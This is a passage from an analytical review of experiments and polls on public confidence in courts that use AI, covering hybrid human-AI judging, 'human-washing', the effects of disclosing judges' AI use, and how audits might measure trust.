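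*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of hybrid procedures. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm or, in the hybrid procedure, a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

According to a seminar announcement, the University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026) also varied how carefully the human judge worked. Some participants read that the judge had made a thorough review and others that the review was brief, both for judges working alone and for judges with an algorithm's advice.

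Participants rated the algorithm as less fair than the human, as in earlier research. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. Chen and colleagues warn that this could lead to "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

Human review closed the whole fairness gap between human and robot courts among White and conservative participants, but only part of it among Black liberals. An earlier summary of the research, the Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), reports that the gap was also smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Some Black participants may have less faith in human judges to begin with, so they would see less difference between a judge and an algorithm and be less reassured to hear that a judge had checked the algorithm's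 work. The published summaries don't establish this explanation.

The result means that auditors can't use public confidence as a test of oversight. If reviewers caught 20% of errors in one court and 60% in another, both courts could truthfully announce that a human reviews every draft, and the public might well find them equally fair. A court concerned only with its reputation would have little reason to pay for the better review.

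The experiment may understate how much people care about careful review, because each participant read about only one procedure. Someone who reads that a judge made a "brief review" may assume that brief reviews are normal, but might rate the procedure lower if they saw it next to a thorough one. People with cases in court don't see a comparison either, though, so the warning about human-washing still applies to them.

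### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, found that human involvement closed only part of the gap. They recruited 1,800 Americans online, a third of them Black, a third Hispanic and a third White. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone.

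On a five-point scale of procedural fairness, the judge who relied on expertise averaged 3.44, the judge who also consulted AI 3.35, and the judge who relied fully on AI 3.21. Combining expertise with AI therefore closed about 61% of the gap between full reliance on AI and expertise alone. For legitimacy, the averages were 3.32, 3.24 and 3.14, and the combination closed about 56% of the gap. All of these differences were statistically significant, but consulting AI lowered ratings only slightly, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation on each scale.

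A smaller experiment supports Chen and colleagues' finding. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 participants that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated the AI's decision as less fair than the human's, both in its procedure and in how it treated people, but rated the hybrid decision much like the human one. This similarity is weak evidence that hybrid decisions carry no penalty. With about 88 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the size of the penalty that Fine and colleagues found.

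Chen and colleagues' experiments were large enough to detect a penalty of that size, so sample size can't explain why they found none overall. Fine and colleagues' results for each racial group suggest a better explanation. The table gives average ratings of procedural fairness.

| Participants and decision | Judge relies on expertise | Judge also consults AI | Judge relies fully on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
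| White, bail | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.15 |
| White, sentencing | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.21 |
| Hispanic, bail | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.21 |
| Hispanic, sentencing | 3.44 | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| Black, bail | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.09 |
| Black, sentencing | 3.59 | 3.32 | 3.49 |

Averaged over bail and sentencing, consulting AI lowered the judge's score by 0.02 points among White participants, 0.05 among Hispanic participants and about 0.20 among Black participants. Black participants accounted for most of the overall drop, while White participants barely reacted, as in Chen and colleagues' study. Fine and colleagues recruited equal numbers from each group, so Black participants count for more in their average than they would in a representative sample.

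This reading needs confirmation. Each figure in the table comes from only about 100 people. When Fine and colleagues combined bail and sentencing decisions, the effect of AI did not differ significantly by race (p = 0.087), although the three-way interaction between race, AI use and type of decision was significant.

The table also contradicts the article's summary, which describes Black participants as more trusting of AI-augmented decisions. Black participants gave higher ratings overall, but they rated the judge who consulted AI slightly lower than White participants did. Among the judges who used AI, they gave higher ratings than both other groups only to the one who relied fully on AI at sentencing. A court that read only the summary might expect AI advice to raise confidence among Black defendants, but these figures suggest that AI advice could lower their confidence.

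The wording of the descriptions may also matter. "Fully relies on their expertise" is flattering and could have raised the standard that the AI-assisted judge had to meet. In Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, the human judges sometimes made only a brief review. An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of AI should describe the human judge's work in the same neutral words to every group.

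### One decision and judges in general

Fine and colleagues also asked participants to pick words that fitted the judge they had read about, such as "honesty" or "biased". Each judge's score was the number of positive words minus the number of negative words. The judge who relied on expertise averaged 7.20, the one who also used AI 5.59, and the one who relied fully on AI 1.41.

The drop from the first judge to the last was about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.4 on the legitimacy scale. Most statements on that scale are about judges in general, such as "Judges are fair and impartial", and one story about one judge is unlikely to change a person's view of all judges much. People's view of a particular decision can therefore change a lot while their general confidence changes little.

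In an experiment for an honors thesis, Zellner (2025) gave 519 Americans an account of a hypothetical judge. Approval was significantly lower when the judge used an AI sentencing tool, and some ratings of the court's legitimacy also fell.

None of these experiments shows which uses of AI people would accept. Glavina's conference abstract, *How Much AI in Courts is Too Much?*, proposes a conjoint experiment to find out, but gives no results. In a conjoint experiment, researchers randomly vary several features of a description, such as the task, the amount of human review and whether the court disclosed the tool, to estimate how much each feature matters. This could help a court choose between uses by showing, for example, whether the public minds an AI-drafted ruling more than an AI-written timeline.

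### What a poll question can show

In November 2025, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) polled 1,000 registered US voters about AI. 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong* reports that 51% thought AI would hurt state courts, 31% thought it would help, and 18% didn't know.

The wording makes these figures hard to interpret. The negative answer was that AI would increase the risk of mistakes that "judges and staff can't always catch" and make court decisions harder to trust. The positive answer was that AI would help courts "work faster and more efficiently". Someone could reasonably believe that AI will make courts both faster and more error-prone, but the three percentages add up to 100, so respondents apparently had to choose one answer. The negative answer also combines two claims, so the poll can't distinguish people who expect only more mistakes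 from those who also expect decisions to be harder to trust.

In 2024, the NCSC found overwhelming support for AI tools that translate documents and simplify legal language. The lower support in 2025 doesn't mean that opinion fell, because the 2024 question was about help for people using the courts and the 2025 question was about the courts' own work.

The share of voters with a great deal or some confidence in state courts was 61% in 2023, 63% in 2024 and 62% in 2025, according to Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds*. These figures don't rule out an effect from AI, because the polls could easily miss a loss of confidence smaller than about 4.4 percentage points. NCSC's *State of the State Courts 2024* gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for one poll, which makes the margin for a change between two such polls about 4.4 points (3.1 × √2).

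Many people also don't know that courts use AI, and a practice they have never heard of can't affect their confidence. EIN Presswire's *New survey finds 73% of Californians unaware courts use AI* (2026) reports that 91% of those surveyed wanted judges to have to disclose when they use AI to draft rulings. It is a press release publicizing the survey, so both figures deserve caution. Few people would say that officials should be free to keep their use of AI secret, so the 91% is probably weak evidence of how much disclosure matters to respondents.

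Confidence also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Lotz (2026), in *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*, reports a September 2026 Gallup poll in which 61% of Americans disapproved of how the US Supreme Court was doing its job, tying the record. Drafting tools in trial courts probably explain little of that disapproval. If a trial court had introduced a tool that summer and then polled local residents, it might have blamed the tool for a fall in confidence that would have happened anyway.

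### Whether disclosure lowers trust

The experiments on judges come close to measuring the effect of disclosure, because only some participants learn that the judge used AI. They suggest that when the judge makes the final decision, the immediate loss of public confidence is small on average, and possibly zero. However, participants learned about the AI from the researchers' description, and might react differently if the judge announced it in a ruling.

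Evidence from other kinds of work is more discouraging. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report thirteen experiments on trust in people such as supervisors, professors and analysts, and in organizations such as investment funds. Those who disclosed that they used AI were consistently trusted less than those who didn't. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. It occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a law requiring judges to disclose AI use would probably not prevent it.

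Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. This may be compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that human review restores perceived fairness, because Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person rather than the fairness of a procedure. People may accept that a judge's review makes a decision fair and still think less of the judge for needing AI.

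Schilke and Reimann's later article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, supports this explanation. Disclosing AI use made people see the work as less typical of how the job is done, the person as less committed to it, and the result as less authentically theirs, and trust fell as a result. If the same applies to judges, some of the loss of trust should fade as AI becomes common, because using it will seem normal. The concern about commitment could last longer, because people who depend on a judge want to know that the judge put in the effort. That concern is reasonable if a tool leads judges to read less of the record.

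Schilke and Reimann acknowledge in an article republished by Stuff (2025) that nobody knows how quickly the penalty would fade. Two other studies suggest that it can be small or absent. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes two experiments in which people read messages from a partner in a trust game played with real money. For the most part, they did not trust or reward the partner less when they learned that AI had helped write the message. Ethical advice resembles judging more closely than a trust game does. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants who had seen that the AI's advice was good preferred it in 53.7% of dilemmas when they didn't know its source and in 47% when they did.

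### Whether concealment costs more

Schilke and Reimann also tested what happens when someone else reveals the AI use. Trust fell further than when people disclosed it themselves. A judge who considers only public trust therefore faces a gamble. If disclosure costs *d* points of trust, exposure costs *e* points, and the chance of exposure is *q*, disclosure is the better choice when

d < q × e

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers public confidence by 4 points, and being exposed for concealing it lowers confidence by 12. Disclosure then does less damage on average if the chance of exposure is more than one in three. If the chance is one in ten, concealment lowers confidence by only 1.2 points on average, so concern for public trust alone would not lead judges to disclose. No study has measured either effect for courts, and exposing one judge could also damage confidence in others who use AI properly.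 The parties' claim to know how a judge handled their case doesn't depend on this calculation.

The known court cases can't show how AI use by itself affects public trust. The public learned that AI had helped produce two federal rulings in 2025 only after lawyers found serious errors in them. Any loss of trust could have come from the errors, the AI or the delay in explaining. An experiment could separate these causes by showing people rulings that differ only in whether the judge used AI, who revealed it, and whether the ruling contained an invented case. If exposure by someone other than the judge lowered trust even when the ruling was sound, concealment would be the cause.

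### Explanations that make people less likely to appeal

Courts could also tell people more than that AI was involved. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports the results of a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. In the study, 859 adults in the UK imagined losing a case that a court had decided with AI assistance. One group received no explanation, another was told how the AI worked, and another was told how it reached its recommendation.

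On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute much of the gain in trust to people feeling that the court respected them.

Everyone in the study knew that the court had used AI, so the study can't show whether a court that disclosed and explained its AI use would be more trusted than one that said nothing. The study also had no group that lost before an unaided judge and received that judge's explanation, so it can't rule out that explanations raise trust in any ruling, with or without AI.

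The drop in appeals is desirable only if the rulings are right, because appeals are one of the main ways to correct judges' mistakes. The participants couldn't check whether the AI's recommendation was sound, so an explanation that reassures the losing side after a correct ruling would reassure it just as well after a wrong one. Before a court adopts such explanations, an auditor should write some for closed cases in which lawyers agree the ruling was wrong, and test whether they also make people less willing to appeal. If they do, the explanations should at least tell people how to challenge the AI's part in the decision.

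### Whether an audit should measure confidence at all

There is a good argument for leaving public confidence out of an audit. An audit should establish whether a court deserves trust, but people's ratings depend on politics, news coverage and the wording of the question as well as the court's conduct. If confidence counted toward the result, a court could improve its score by publicizing a human review that catches almost no errors, or fail because people dislike a careful and lawful use of AI.

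However, courts depend on people obeying rulings they dislike, and Fine and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more likely to comply when they find the process fair. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, argues that the legitimacy of law depends on both correct decisions and social acceptance, which comes from trust. On this view, a court has a problem if half the public refuses to accept its tools, even if those tools are excellent.

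The public can also help decide what an audit should test. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 Germans about the risks and benefits they expected from two uses of generative AI, and how they weighed them against each other. In the first use, legal consultation, people ask a chatbot about their legal problem. In the second, mediation, a tool instead of a human judge reads both sides' documents and proposes a solution. Neither use is a judge's drafting tool, so the answers can't settle the dispute over hybrid procedures.

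The method is still valuable. Kieslich and colleagues point out that a general rating of risk doesn't reveal whether people fear wrong answers, discrimination or a lack of empathy. Courts need to respond to these fears differently. A planted-error test could address the first, but it wouldn't help someone who wants a human to listen to their story. Kieslich and colleagues also object that experts and companies usually decide how much risk is acceptable without asking the people affected.

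The best solution is to measure public confidence but report it separately, so that a high rating cannot make up for a failed test. An auditor should also check whether people's confidence changes with evidence about the quality of judges' review. Researchers could tell every participant that a judge reviews all AI drafts, then tell one random group that judges catch 60% of planted errors and another that they catch 20%. If the two groups rate the courts about the same, people are responding to the presence of a human rather than the quality of the review. If the ratings differ sharply, publishing the results of planted-error tests would give courts a reason to improve.

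Low confidence can also be evidence of a real problem in the courts. Black participants seem less reassured by human review, and they may be reacting to real differences in how judges treat people, like those researchers found in Virginia's sentencing. An auditor should investigate that possibility before recommending a campaign to improve the court's image.

### Following people with cases in court

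Almost all of this evidence comes from people imagining a case. Real litigants have more at stake, know how the judge treated them, and live with the result. A court that tries out a drafting tool could survey litigants soon after filing, just after the ruling, and a year later. Each survey should ask separately about the fairness of the procedure, trust in the judge, and confidence in the courts. The later two should also ask whether the person believes the judge used AI, since many won't know and some will guess wrongly.

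The court should make the tool available in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Suppose 60% of litigants in each half have confidence in the courts at the start, and a year later confidence has fallen to 55% in cases with the tool and 57% in cases without it. The tool accounts for two points of the five-point fall, because confidence also fell three points without it. Most surveys could not distinguish a two-point difference from chance, so the court would need a large sample. To detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, the size of the penalty in Fine and colleagues' experiment, it would need about 390 replies in each half. If 40% of people answer the last survey, it would have to invite nearly 2,000 people in total.

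Winners usually think better of a court than losers do, so the auditor should report the two groups' answers separately as well as together. Comparing only losers could mislead if the tool changed who lost. The auditor should also compare reply rates, because an evicted tenant is harder to reach a year later than the landlord. If the tool led to more evictions and the evicted tenants didn't reply, average confidence among those who did could rise.
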